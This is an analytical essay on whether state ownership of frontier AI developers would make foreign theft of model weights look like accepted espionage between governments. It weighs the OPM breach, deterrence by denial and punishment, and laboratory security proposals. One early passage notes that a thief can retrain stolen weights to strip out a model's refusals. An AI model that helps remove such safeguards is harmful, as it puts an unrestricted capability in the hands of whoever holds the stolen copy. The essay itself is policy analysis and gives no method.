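# How government ownership of frontier AI would change the legitimacy of espionage against it

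## Spying, ownership and frontier AI: the background

Governments routinely spy on one another and mostly tolerate it, but the United States and a number of other countries condemn stealing company secrets to help rival companies. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the organizations that build them. In the United States, its secrets are company secrets, because private firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic build the models. Some politicians and writers now want the government to own part or all of those firms. If it did, a foreign spy who stole a model might be stealing from the state.

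Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into the network of a leading American AI company and, over some weeks, copies out the file that holds the company's best model. American officials can say that a foreign state robbed a business. Now suppose the government had already bought the company and moved the file to a federal laboratory, and the same service stole the same model by the same method. One government would then have lost a secret to another, a loss that American intelligence services routinely try to inflict on foreign governments. Does the change of victim make the theft more legitimate between states, and would it change anything for the thief?

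### What the thief carries off

A frontier AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts with roughly random weights and repeatedly adjusts them, using an enormous body of text and other data, until the model produces useful outputs. Nearly all the expense is in finding the right weights, which are then a file like any other. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

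Model weights are an unusual kind of secret because a thief can use them without understanding why they have the values they do. A thief with suitable chips can load the weights and soon have a working model, whereas someone who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to find the alloys, learn to cast the blades and destroy many engines in testing. A thief can also retrain the stolen model to remove any refusals the developer built in. The developer still has its own copy and may not notice the theft.

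Anthropic's Mythos shows why a state might want such a file. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Anthropic held the model back from general release because of its ability to find software flaws, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. Reports in early June 2026 suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A foreign service that stole the weights could use them to look for weaknesses in American networks, whereas a stolen memo about Mythos would only tell it what the Americans can do.

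Stolen weights are of limited use. The thief needs chips to run the model, and a great many of them to serve more than a few users. The weights also don't contain the know-how for building the next model. Schneier and Sanders (2026) point out in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that frontier models lose their value within months, once a newer one appears. A theft therefore provides a temporary capability, which may be enough for an intelligence service that wants to break into foreign networks this year.

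### What states tolerate and what they condemn

Espionage is the secret gathering of information that its holder wants to keep confidential. Much of it is accepted intelligence collection, which states punish under their own laws but do not treat as a breach of the rules between states. A government that finds a spy in its defense ministry will jail the spy, expel a few diplomats and perhaps protest publicly. It does not usually claim that the other state had no right to spy, since it spies on other governments too.

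In commercial espionage, a state steals business secrets to give companies a competitive advantage. The rule against it is a norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is law. The best-known statement of this norm is the 2015 understanding in which Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged that neither government would steal business secrets by cyber means to benefit companies.

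Nobody had model weights in mind in 2015. Weights are business secrets, because companies sell access to the models, but the NSA's reported use of Mythos suggests they are also tools of intelligence work. A government takeover of a developer would not remove this ambiguity, because a nationalized OpenAI that kept selling ChatGPT subscriptions would be a state enterprise with customers, competitors and trade secrets.

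### Ways for a government to own a developer

State ownership covers arrangements that have little in common beyond a government's name somewhere on the title.

The mildest form of government ownership is a minority shareholding. The US government already owns shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing companies, often taken in return for federal money that was originally meant to come without an ownership stake, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). The standard example is the chipmaker Intel, in which President Donald Trump negotiated a 9.9 percent stake worth about $10 billion in August 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that his leverage was grants that Washington had promised Intel but not yet paid. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* distinguishes such deals, which are investments in firms the government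 considers strategic, from the rescues of 2008, which were meant to prevent a collapse.

A shareholder owns shares in a company, not the company's assets. If a US federal fund held 5 percent of OpenAI, the model weights would still belong to OpenAI, and a foreign intelligence service that copied them would still be stealing from a company. A stake that small seems unlikely to lead other states to treat the theft as spying on a government.

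A majority purchase would give the government the votes to run the company, but the company would still hold the weights. The price is a serious obstacle. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Half of that is $650 billion, or about 65 times the Intel stake. That figure excludes any premium for control and covers only one of several developers.

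The United States uses another arrangement for nuclear weapons research. At Los Alamos, the Department of Energy owns the laboratory, and a contractor runs it and employs the staff. Los Alamos is not generally considered a business, despite its private operator. An AI laboratory set up this way would probably be the clearest real version of the federal laboratory in the opening case. It would be a government site working on government orders, and the government would treat the weights as its own.

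The most complete form of government ownership is an ordinary state agency. Schneier, a security technologist, and Sanders propose turning OpenAI and Anthropic into government agencies if investors give up on them. Each company would be split into a research side, run by public managers along the lines of the national laboratories, and data centers, run much like water or electricity utilities under local or regional ownership. The split would affect espionage in a way Schneier and Sanders don't discuss, because a data center has to hold the weights to run the model. A thief could therefore target a regional utility instead of a federal agency. They also hope that public models would be "open, transparent and responsive", and if "open" included publishing the weights, spies would not need to steal them.

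### Control without ownership

A government can decide what happens to an AI model without owning it. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay written before 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, lists thirteen sets of policy levers that the US government could use on AI developers, including oversight, security requirements, limits on customers and shareholding. In the comments, one of its authors wrote that ownership of frontier AI "is not the same as control", and doubted that ownership would add much for a government that already got its way on national security.

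Events since then mostly bear this out. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department threatened to change Anthropic's terms of service by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. In the end it designated the company a supply chain risk, as jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* recounts, but did not buy a share in it. In June the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's strongest model, after officials came to believe that users could get around its safeguards. An executive order that month set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. The Cairo Review describes the result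 as state access without formal state control, in which the government evaluates the models and uses them early but does not own or operate them.

The same article describes how the US government might take more control. The government would first require reporting and testing, then gain a say over training runs and releases, and then bring developers into classified work and secure facilities. Nationalization would become a serious option only if these measures failed or after a crisis. The article's possible triggers are a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major advance that regulators learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

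If that is right, ownership would rarely change by itself. By the time the government took ownership of a developer, the staff might already have clearances and the models might already be on classified networks. The opening case changes only ownership, which is useful for analysis but unlikely to happen. Some of the changes people expect from state ownership, especially better security, could come years before it or without it, and the government could also take a 5 percent stake without any of them following.

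Foreign governments may treat an AI company as part of the state before the state formally owns it. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China. It says Chinese analysts take this, together with the Pentagon dispute, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security once AI becomes a core strategic capability. An officer in Beijing who had to decide whether Anthropic was a business or an arm of the American state could find evidence for either answer. American analysts have the same problem with Chinese companies. Beijing steers its AI companies through procurement, licensing, party channels and the allocation of computing power, so it can make a private developer serve national ends without changing who formally owns it. Beijing may also be buying stakes. The Wire China's *Are Government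 Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* says that a state-backed fund was reportedly finalizing talks to invest in DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers. A rule about states stealing on behalf of companies is harder to apply when the state owns part of the company that benefits.

### Proposals for government ownership in 2026

On June 5 Trump told reporters aboard Air Force One that his administration was discussing taking stakes in major AI companies, confirming a NOTUS report from the night before, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026). The candidates included OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, 2026). Trump said he wanted to make the American public "a partner with the companies", possibly with dividends, The Next Web reported in *Trump wants the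 American public to own a piece of OpenAI*. Some of the companies had not expected the proposal, according to four people cited in the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026). OpenAI had less reason to be surprised, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pitched government stakes to the administration in early 2025.

Trump's advisers then discussed what to do with the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favored using them to seed Trump Accounts, a federal savings scheme for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, according to *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026). Both ideas concern who gets the money, and neither would put a federal official in charge of a model.

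The most concrete offer came from OpenAI. CTV News' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* relays a July 2 Financial Times report that the company had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake and had proposed that other American AI firms do the same. Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the talks who called them "very preliminary". It also notes that a stake would give the government a financial interest in its own decisions on whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake.

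Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, filed in June, would put 50 percent of the voting shares of US AI companies into a public fund, ten times the 5 percent stake OpenAI floated. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion and expected it to pay every American $1,000 a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. Half the votes is just short of control, but it is enough to block most decisions. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called the plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization, according to Ma (2026), *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*.

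Calls for complete public ownership have come from outside government. In August, Schneier and Sanders called for it if the companies first fail in the markets. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for it without that condition in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), published on October 30, and compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. He wrote that the owners should get "$20 and bus fare" in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), published three days later in reply to readers who took his proposal for a bailout.

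Neither the White House nor any leading developer had announced a government stake by early December 2026, and The Cairo Review's judgment that the United States is not close to formal nationalization still looks right. A small shareholding is the most likely form of government ownership in the near term, and it would do the least to make a stolen model look like a government secret.

### Three views of the question

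Hardly anyone has written about how government ownership would affect the legitimacy of stealing frontier AI. The debate over nationalization is mostly about money, safety and democratic control, and the rules on espionage developed before AI laboratories had much worth stealing. Anyone who wants an answer has to piece together arguments from work on related subjects.

One view is that government ownership would turn the theft of a frontier model's weights into accepted intelligence collection. Governments spy on each other's weapons programs without calling it a violation, and a federal AI laboratory would be another such program. Another view is that ownership would make theft harder and riskier, because the thief would face a government's defenses and possibly its retaliation. Ownership may also matter very little, if other states' condemnation depends on how the thief uses the weights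 and not on who owned them.

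## The case that state ownership would make theft accepted intelligence collection

The view that government ownership would turn theft into ordinary spying rests on a short argument. Its pieces are familiar from the way American officials talk about espionage, and put together they run like this:

1. States tolerate spying on each other's governments.
2. A nationalized AI project is a government project.
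3. Therefore a state that stole from a nationalized AI project would meet less condemnation, fewer protests from the victim's allies and weaker penalties than a state that stole from a private company.

The second premise is safest for a federal laboratory on the Los Alamos model, so that is the case to assume here.

Even then, the conclusion depends on the further assumption that states tolerate spying on anything a government owns, including software that can break into other computers. It also groups together public condemnation and retaliation, which can occur separately. A victim can keep quiet in public and still impose sanctions, or denounce a theft and then do nothing.

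### Reciprocity

States tolerate spying largely because they do it themselves. A government that spies on rival governments can't easily call the practice illegitimate. Lawyers call this *tu quoque* ("you too"), which means roughly that a state has no standing to complain about something it does. A ban would also require a government to give up its own spying, so it would want one only if it lost more secrets than it gained.

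President Trump has acknowledged American spying on China more openly than most presidents would. On the flight home from his May 2026 summit in Beijing, he told reporters that he had raised cyberattacks and espionage with Xi, who brought up American operations in China in response. "We spy like hell on them too," Trump said, according to Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026).

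American officials have long distinguished commercial espionage from other spying. US agencies are not supposed to steal business secrets for the benefit of American firms, so the United States can condemn other countries for doing it without hypocrisy. Government ownership of frontier AI might weaken that position. If China steals a model's weights from a private company, American officials can say that China did something the United States doesn't do. If China stole them from a federal laboratory, it could reply that the NSA would do the same to a Chinese state laboratory, and the NSA very likely would try.

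Trump has already weakened the exception. In a Fox News interview in June 2025, Maria Bartiromo complained that China had hacked American telecom networks and stolen intellectual property. Trump replied, "You don't think we do that to them? We do," according to The Independent's *Trump leaves Maria Bartiromo speechless after suggesting US is hacking China*. He may have had only the telecom hacking in mind. But the less carefully American leaders defend the exception for companies now, the less they would lose by bringing an AI developer under state ownership.

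### The theft of the personnel files

The best evidence that American officials accept spying on their own government comes from the breach of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which the government disclosed in 2015. OPM, the federal government's human resources department, kept employment records and the files of people vetted for security clearances.

In November 2013 the intruders got into an OPM database and removed manuals that could help them map its systems, according to the timeline in IAPP's *21.5 Million Breached in Second OPM Hack*. Between May 2014 and April 2015 they were in a network that held the 127-page forms that applicants for security clearances fill in. They appear to have entered government networks with login credentials from an employee of KeyPoint Government Solutions, a contractor that worked on OPM's systems.

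The theft of personnel data affected 4.2 million people and the theft of background investigations affected 21.5 million, according to Rep. Wittman's office's *OPM Data Breach FAQs* (2015). Defense One's *Second OPM Hack Stole Data of 21.5M People, Including Biometric* (2015) reported that about 3.6 million people were in both groups, which gives a total of roughly 22.1 million. Of the 21.5 million, 19.7 million had applied for a background investigation, and most of the other 1.8 million were applicants' spouses or partners. In September OPM (2015) raised its count of people with stolen fingerprints from 1.1 million to 5.6 million.

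The background files included Social Security numbers, health and financial histories, the names of relatives and friends, and what investigators had learned in interviews. A foreign intelligence service could use them to identify Americans with access to secrets and learn about their debts and illnesses. It might also work out who was serving under cover.

Michael Hayden, a retired general who had run both the NSA and the CIA, called the theft "honorable espionage work" in June 2015, according to The Hill's *Ex-CIA head*. He thought the United States should be ashamed of protecting the files so badly. He said he would have taken the equivalent Chinese records without thinking twice or asking permission. Wittes (2015) quoted the remarks in *Michael Hayden*, a post on the legal site Lawfare, and agreed completely.

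In another remark, quoted in The Diplomat's *US Indicts 4 Members of Chinese Military for Equifax Data Breach* (2020), Hayden described the breach as "legitimate state espionage", in which one government seeks information from another that could help its national security. A theft of weights from a federal laboratory would fit that description fairly well, at least if the thief kept the model for its own intelligence work.

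Hayden had retired and could speak freely, but James Clapper was still Director of National Intelligence, overseeing the American intelligence agencies, when he told a conference on June 25, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." He added that American agencies wouldn't have hesitated for a minute, given the chance. Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China 'leading suspect' in OPM breach* notes that Clapper did not directly blame the Chinese government, which denied involvement.

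Clapper drew the distinction more formally on September 29, four days after Obama and Xi announced the 2015 understanding. According to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *United States Cybersecurity Policy and Threats* (2016), Senator Mazie Hirono asked him whether the OPM breach counted as espionage, and he said yes. Although the breach was egregious, he said, he wouldn't necessarily call it an attack, but rather a form of theft or espionage. He said the understanding with China dealt with stealing data to give Chinese commercial firms or defense industries an advantage, and he didn't believe the two countries had agreed to stop spying on each other.

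### What the government did about it

The Obama administration decided not to blame China publicly, although officials privately had little doubt that it was responsible. SBS's *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game in espionage*, a Washington Post report from the summer of 2015, gives the fullest account. Officials didn't want to reveal how they knew. They apparently did not try to retaliate directly or corrupt the stolen data. They thought criminal charges unlikely, and one security official explained why: "Are they going to start to indict NSA guys?" That official had a practical worry that China might charge American officers in return.

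US officials kept sanctions open as an option, but might explain the reason for any they imposed only to Beijing, according to Reuters' *US Unlikely to Blame China Publicly Over OPM Data Breach* (2015). Welna (2015) reported on NPR that they had announced none by September 10. That day, Clapper cautioned Congress against punishing other states for intrusions carried out for espionage, and cited the saying about people who live in glass houses.

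Most of the response was defensive. The government cut the number of OPM accounts with special privileges, added login steps and patched software flaws. Counterintelligence officers also tried to stop China from using the files to find federal employees it could recruit.

The administration handled commercial theft very differently. In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers over hacks of U.S. Steel, Westinghouse and other companies. In September 2015, shortly before Xi's state visit, the administration threatened sanctions. Clapper told the senators that the threat appeared to have brought a Chinese minister to Washington to negotiate the understanding on commercial theft.

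The difference in treatment between OPM and the 2014 case is better evidence for the norm than the restraint over OPM alone, which other concerns could explain. Officials had sources to protect, and Clapper said that fear of unintended consequences made any response difficult, according to *OPM computer attack highlights bigger issue* (Garamone, 2015). Xi was also about to visit. But prosecutors must have faced similar worries about sources and Chinese retaliation in 2014, and they brought charges anyway.

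In 2020 the Justice Department charged four Chinese military officers with hacking Equifax, a private credit bureau, and taking the personal data of a large share of the American population. The stolen data was similar to what was taken from OPM, but the victim was a company. In the Justice Department's *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*, Barr said that the United States doesn't normally charge foreign military or intelligence officers who are abroad. He described traditional intelligence activity as a separate sphere that domestic criminal law should leave alone, with exceptions. The comparison is imperfect because a different president was in office and relations with China were worse, but it is about as close as the record comes to two cases that differ mainly in ownership.

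There is much less evidence on allied protests. In 2015 the administration made no official accusation against China, so allied governments had no accusation to join. It seems reasonable to expect that allies would also not protest a theft from a federal AI laboratory if Washington again kept quiet. Many allies also spy on governments, so they would be open to the same charge of hypocrisy. But that is an inference from how reciprocity works, and the OPM case can't confirm it.

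### A bigger prize

Nationalization might also invite theft for a reason unrelated to legitimacy. In Forethought's rough research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider plans to merge Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) into a single project.

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that it's "not clear" whether merging AI projects into one would make theft more or less likely. They expect a single project to be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and probably access to the government's best protection. But it might also provoke more serious attacks, and sooner, before its defenses were ready. If the project grew large enough, its staff and buildings could even give thieves more ways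 in than several smaller projects would.

They think the effect would depend on the thief. Better security would keep out weaker groups, whose motives might not change much. China has the skills and resources for a serious attempt, and they expect it to respond to a merger by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the weights. So a merger might do more to keep a dangerous model from minor actors than from China.

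Davidson and Hadshar discuss the motive for theft but make no claim about whether other states would accept it. An intelligence service that wanted the weights enough might try to steal them even if other states would condemn it. Davidson and Hadshar's argument also concerns merging projects, which is different from nationalizing them. The US government could nationalize OpenAI and leave Anthropic and Google in private hands, so a thief would still have several targets. The argument applies to nationalization mainly where the government puts all its frontier work in one place.

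If the government owned frontier AI, foreign intelligence agencies would have a more valuable target and, if the legitimacy argument is right, would face weaker diplomatic consequences for stealing from it. They would also be less likely to succeed. The target's greater value seems to be a stronger incentive than the weaker consequences. The US response to the hacking of American companies included charges in 2014 against five officers who were in China and unlikely ever to stand trial. Avoiding such charges would be a small benefit compared with the value of a leading model.

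### Stolen facts and stolen capabilities

The OPM case may be a poor guide to AI because the thieves took personnel files, which reveal facts about a government. Losing them can do great harm, but the victim can limit it by moving exposed officers and warning the rest. Model weights are a capability that the thief can use, and staff training would not take a copied model away from the thief. Hayden and Clapper might have been less generous about the theft of a working weapon than they were about a loss of information.

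The best reply is that states have always spied on weapons programs too, as Soviet agents did on the atomic bomb. Clapper's September testimony supports this reply better than his remarks on OPM do. Senator Joe Manchin noted that China's J-20 and J-31 fighters closely resembled the American F-22 and F-35, and asked why the United States didn't retaliate. Clapper answered that this was espionage, that the United States practiced cyber espionage too and wasn't bad at it, and that people in glass houses shouldn't throw rocks. So he publicly applied the reciprocity argument to the theft of a military capability.

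The committee's chairman, John McCain, called Clapper's answer astounding and asked whether it was then acceptable for China to steal America's most important secrets. Clapper replied that he hadn't called it a good thing and was saying only that both nations did it.

The fighter exchange supports the reply, but it also suggests that nationalization might change less than the argument about ownership implies. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work told the same hearing that China had stolen information from American defense contractors and used it to develop its own systems. If Clapper could treat thefts from these private companies as espionage, then a firm's work for the military may have been enough to make it a legitimate target, even without government ownership. Anthropic, which has reportedly put engineers inside the NSA, might already be in that position.

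Clapper wasn't consistent about it either. A few minutes after the exchange over fighters, he told Hirono that the understanding with China covered theft that benefited defense industries, as copying a fighter design surely does. Stolen weights that ended up with a Chinese arms maker would raise the same problem, and an American official could quote Clapper in support of either side.

The amount of harm might matter as well. Admiral Mike Rogers, then head of the NSA, wondered at the hearing whether espionage could be acceptable only up to some level, perhaps 10 million or 20 million records. Clapper said that the United States and the Soviet Union had set no limits on collecting intelligence during the Cold War, and that nobody had agreed on any limits for cyberspace. A victim could still announce a limit after a theft. The theft of a leading AI model seems more likely to prompt this than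 the theft of any number of personnel files. American officials would probably describe the theft of model weights from a federal laboratory as espionage but respond more harshly than they did to the OPM breach.

### Legitimate targets and unopposed thieves

Officials who called OPM a legitimate target still thought the thief should face consequences. Clapper, in the same appearance in which he saluted the Chinese, said such hacks would continue until they carried some kind of penalty. Work told the senators that the recent intrusions, including OPM's, were more than "espionage of convenience" and threatened national security. Senator Martin Heinrich said that in a less digital age the United States would have expelled or jailed an agent who tried to steal its personnel files, and everyone would have considered this proportionate. The United States also imposed sanctions on Russia after the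 SolarWinds compromise of federal agencies, so spying on a government doesn't guarantee a mild response.

A defender of the argument can accept all of this, because the claim is only that penalties would be weaker. The defender can also point out that the traditional penalties for spying work badly against hackers, since a government can't expel or arrest an officer who works from Beijing. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, told the Washington Post that arrests and expulsions had been important deterrents in the Cold War, but that a hacker in China or Russia runs no personal risk. If the victim also gives up indictments and sanctions because it reserves them for commercial theft, it can do little except improve its defenses and spy more itself. The Obama administration was in roughly this position in 2015.

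This is a good reply, but it depends on the government making the same choice again. The people who expressed professional admiration for the OPM theft came from the intelligence agencies, which would lose the most from any rule against spying on governments. Elected politicians reacted differently. McCain and Senator Kelly Ayotte wanted to know what the administration would do about the theft, and Senator Susan Collins saw deterrent value in showing that the United States knew who was responsible. A president who had nationalized an AI developer in the name of national security, and then lost its best model, would face much more of this pressure, and few presidents would want to respond by praising the thieves.

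## The case that state ownership would raise the cost of stealing AI

That pressure on a president is one reason to think state ownership would protect frontier AI, whatever other governments thought of the theft. A thief who breaks into a company's network mostly faces the company's own security team, while one who targets a federal laboratory has to get past counterintelligence officers, armed guards and employees who know they could go to prison for leaking. If the theft succeeds, the victim is a government with sanctions, cyber units and an army, and some of its prestige depends on the project. The thief is therefore less likely to succeed and has more reason to fear retaliation. Nobody seems to have made this argument in full, but most of its parts appear in proposals for guarding AI laboratories.

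The case that state ownership would deter theft relies on two mechanisms. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, while deterrence by punishment threatens consequences afterwards. The argument that ownership would turn theft into ordinary spying concerns only punishment, since security measures work equally well whether or not other states approve of the theft. Someone could therefore accept that argument and still expect nationalization to reduce theft by making it harder.

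Karl Mueller applies both mechanisms to AI projects in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The chapter is about preventive attack, in which a state sabotages or bombs a rival's project to stop it from winning, but much of the analysis carries over to theft. Denial requires the defender to spend money and accept slower research up front, and it may achieve little if some weak points remain, because the attacker can choose where to strike. Punishment looks cheaper for a country that already has a large military. But attackers may not believe the threat, especially if their attacks are limited or ambiguous, and those who expect to stay hidden may not be deterred at all.

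Karl Mueller notes in the chapter that attacks subtle enough to hide may also do less damage. That is plausible for sabotage, but a thief who quietly copies a file has the whole file. The threat of punishment should therefore deter theft less well than sabotage, so deterring theft would depend more on denial. The chapter also raises the possibility that China would let the Americans win the race and concentrate on collecting the results by espionage, which would make theft the main thing to deter.

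### What a government could add to the defense

The best-known argument for state-grade protection is now mostly of historical interest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. *Situational Awareness* compared security at the leading laboratories to that of random startups and predicted that the laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within one to two years. It also cited an unnamed security expert, who thought that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI if it made this its top priority. The expert thought that getting the probability down to single digits would take "more or less, a government project". This is one person's guess, reported second hand, but it puts a rough number on what a government would add.

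Most of Aschenbrenner's reasons concerned powers that companies lack. A government can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on what the NSA knows about state hackers. The measures his essay lists as necessary include data centers with no connection to outside networks, researchers who work only in sealed rooms built for secret material, approval from several people before anyone runs code, and constant attempts by the NSA or a similar body to break in.

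Aschenbrenner wanted the same protection for the data centers that run finished models as for those that train them. A nationalized developer that kept selling to the public would find this difficult, because machines with no outside connection cannot easily serve millions of customers. A state laboratory that did only secret work could meet the standard more easily, but it would have to give up the revenue from public sales.

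The essay also makes an argument about incentives, which may be the best reason to think that ownership itself matters. Suppose a security measure slows research by 10 percent. A company that adopts it alone falls behind its competitors, so it has a reason to refuse even if the country would gain from every company adopting it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports a blunter version of this point from a former OpenAI researcher, who guessed that OpenAI expected a light punishment at most for bad security, whereas slowing down to improve it could make the company lose the race. A government that owned the laboratory could order the slower and safer procedure.

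Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year asking more than 100 specialists how a US government-backed project to build superintelligence could work. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Yet as of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Both could be true, because a company might not notice a theft and would have little reason to announce one. But outsiders don't know how often attacks on private laboratories succeed, so they can't tell how much a government could improve on the laboratories' security.

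Harris and Harris connect denial to punishment. They think perfect security is impossible and that the goal should be to make attacks so difficult that they can be attributed, which makes the threat of retaliation credible. Presumably their reasoning is that very few groups could get through a strong defense, which shortens the list of suspects. Harris and Harris also want to pair the project with an offensive counterintelligence team that looks for spies and acts against hostile services abroad, which a company can't do on its own authority.

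But most of the energy, defense and national security specialists they interviewed, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris suggest a public-private partnership in which a department, probably Energy, would supervise at a high level and closely monitor security. They also think the official clearance process is too slow to use, and that a good private firm could check backgrounds faster and better.

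Ownership would not change where the hardware comes from either. A federal data center would need transformers, generators and server parts from the same suppliers as a private one, and some components have no supplier outside China. It would also attract sabotage. Harris and Harris describe an attack, with the method redacted, that could put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months or more at a cost of $20,000 to $30,000. The government would then have to stop work or move the model to a less secure site. Spies who can't steal the model from the federal data center may therefore be able to force such a move by sabotaging it.

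The US government would have to make a nationalized laboratory safer than a private one, and Aschenbrenner admitted that its security record is imperfect. The essay's list of successful hacks by states includes two against governments, the theft of the OPM files and the infiltration of an atomic weapons program whose computers had no outside connection. More recently, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that former officials had told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

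### The missing threat

The case for ownership rests partly on better security and partly on a thief's expectation that a government would respond to an attack on its own project. The most relevant work on the second point is *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a research agenda for AI security. To develop it, the team interviewed senior experts and then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored candidate research topics for importance. Seven more experts judged how hard each topic would be to carry out.

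A national AI deterrence strategy ranked first in importance in the resulting table, although a heading elsewhere in the document labels it number ten. It was not among the ten most cost-effective priorities, which fits the authors' remark that many of the most important ones were also among the hardest to carry out. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, and they disclose that several of their recommendations could bring it business. They do not name the deterrence strategy among these, so the conflict of interest seems to matter less here than for, say, their proposals on auditing.

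The ranking came from the workshop, but individual experts wrote the supporting arguments, so the 14 participants did not necessarily endorse what follows. The argument for a deterrence strategy is that private companies hold most frontier AI, unlike traditional defense assets, and the United States has never said what it would do if another state stole or sabotaged it. Gekker and colleagues say this leaves the American position ambiguous, and adversaries could reasonably conclude that the risk of stealing frontier AI is acceptable.

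Gekker and colleagues want the government to commit itself to protecting private assets, with responses such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences if a state steals model weights. They do not propose nationalization, though it looks like a way to remove the doubt if private ownership is its source. Officials would write a detailed internal policy, most of it classified, and a short, deliberately less specific public statement. The policy would also have to settle how to act on attribution, the finding of who carried out an operation. They say the US government usually works out who was behind a major cyber operation but has more trouble proving it in public.

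Gekker and colleagues also warn that such a strategy could backfire, because a government that explicitly names AI as a strategic target may advertise how valuable and vulnerable the models are. They are discussing public statements, but nationalization would surely send the same message more strongly. Spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a developer would show every foreign intelligence service how much the government thinks the weights are worth. Davidson and Hadshar expected a merged Western project to have a similar effect on China.

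Nationalization would not by itself create a threat of retaliation. The US government owned the Office of Personnel Management's files, yet it had no settled response when their theft was discovered in 2015. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a project under direct US government control, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Her design includes a geopolitics division that would plan in advance how to respond to emergencies, including the theft of model weights, so she apparently does not expect government control to settle the response.

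### When an attack pays

A simple inequality helps to show how much each of these considerations matters. An attack is worth making if

p × V > C + q × P

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is the value of the stolen model to the thief, C is the cost of the operation, q is the chance that the victim answers it, and P is the penalty if it does. Denial works by lowering p and raising C. Punishment works through q and P, and better attribution raises q.

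V should count only what the thief gains over the next best way of getting the same thing. Lohn (2026) testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the Chinese Communist Party seems to treat cyber operations as one of many tools for acquiring American technology, alongside buying data from vendors and intercepting it in transit. Another alternative is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. If China can already get most of a model's capabilities this way, stealing the weights is worth less.

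The table uses invented numbers in arbitrary units to show how the parts interact.

| Target | Expected gain (p × V) | Operating cost (C) | Expected penalty (q × P) | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 10 | 10 | Yes, 50 > 20 |
| State project, spying accepted | 0.2 × 150 = 30 | 25 | 2 | Yes, 30 > 27 |
| State project, firm penalties | 0.2 × 150 = 30 | 25 | 10 | No, 30 < 35 |
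| State project, stronger defenses, spying accepted | 0.1 × 150 = 15 | 25 | 2 | No, 15 < 27 |
| State project, stronger defenses, firm penalties | 0.1 × 150 = 15 | 25 | 10 | No, 15 < 35 |

Attacking the company is an easy decision for the thief. The attack has an even chance of success, costs little, and carries an expected penalty of 10, such as a 50 percent chance of a penalty of 20. Nationalization makes the prize more valuable, because the government has concentrated its best work in one place, but it cuts the chance of success to 20 percent and more than doubles the cost of the operation. The expected penalty falls to 2 because other states now accept the theft as spying.

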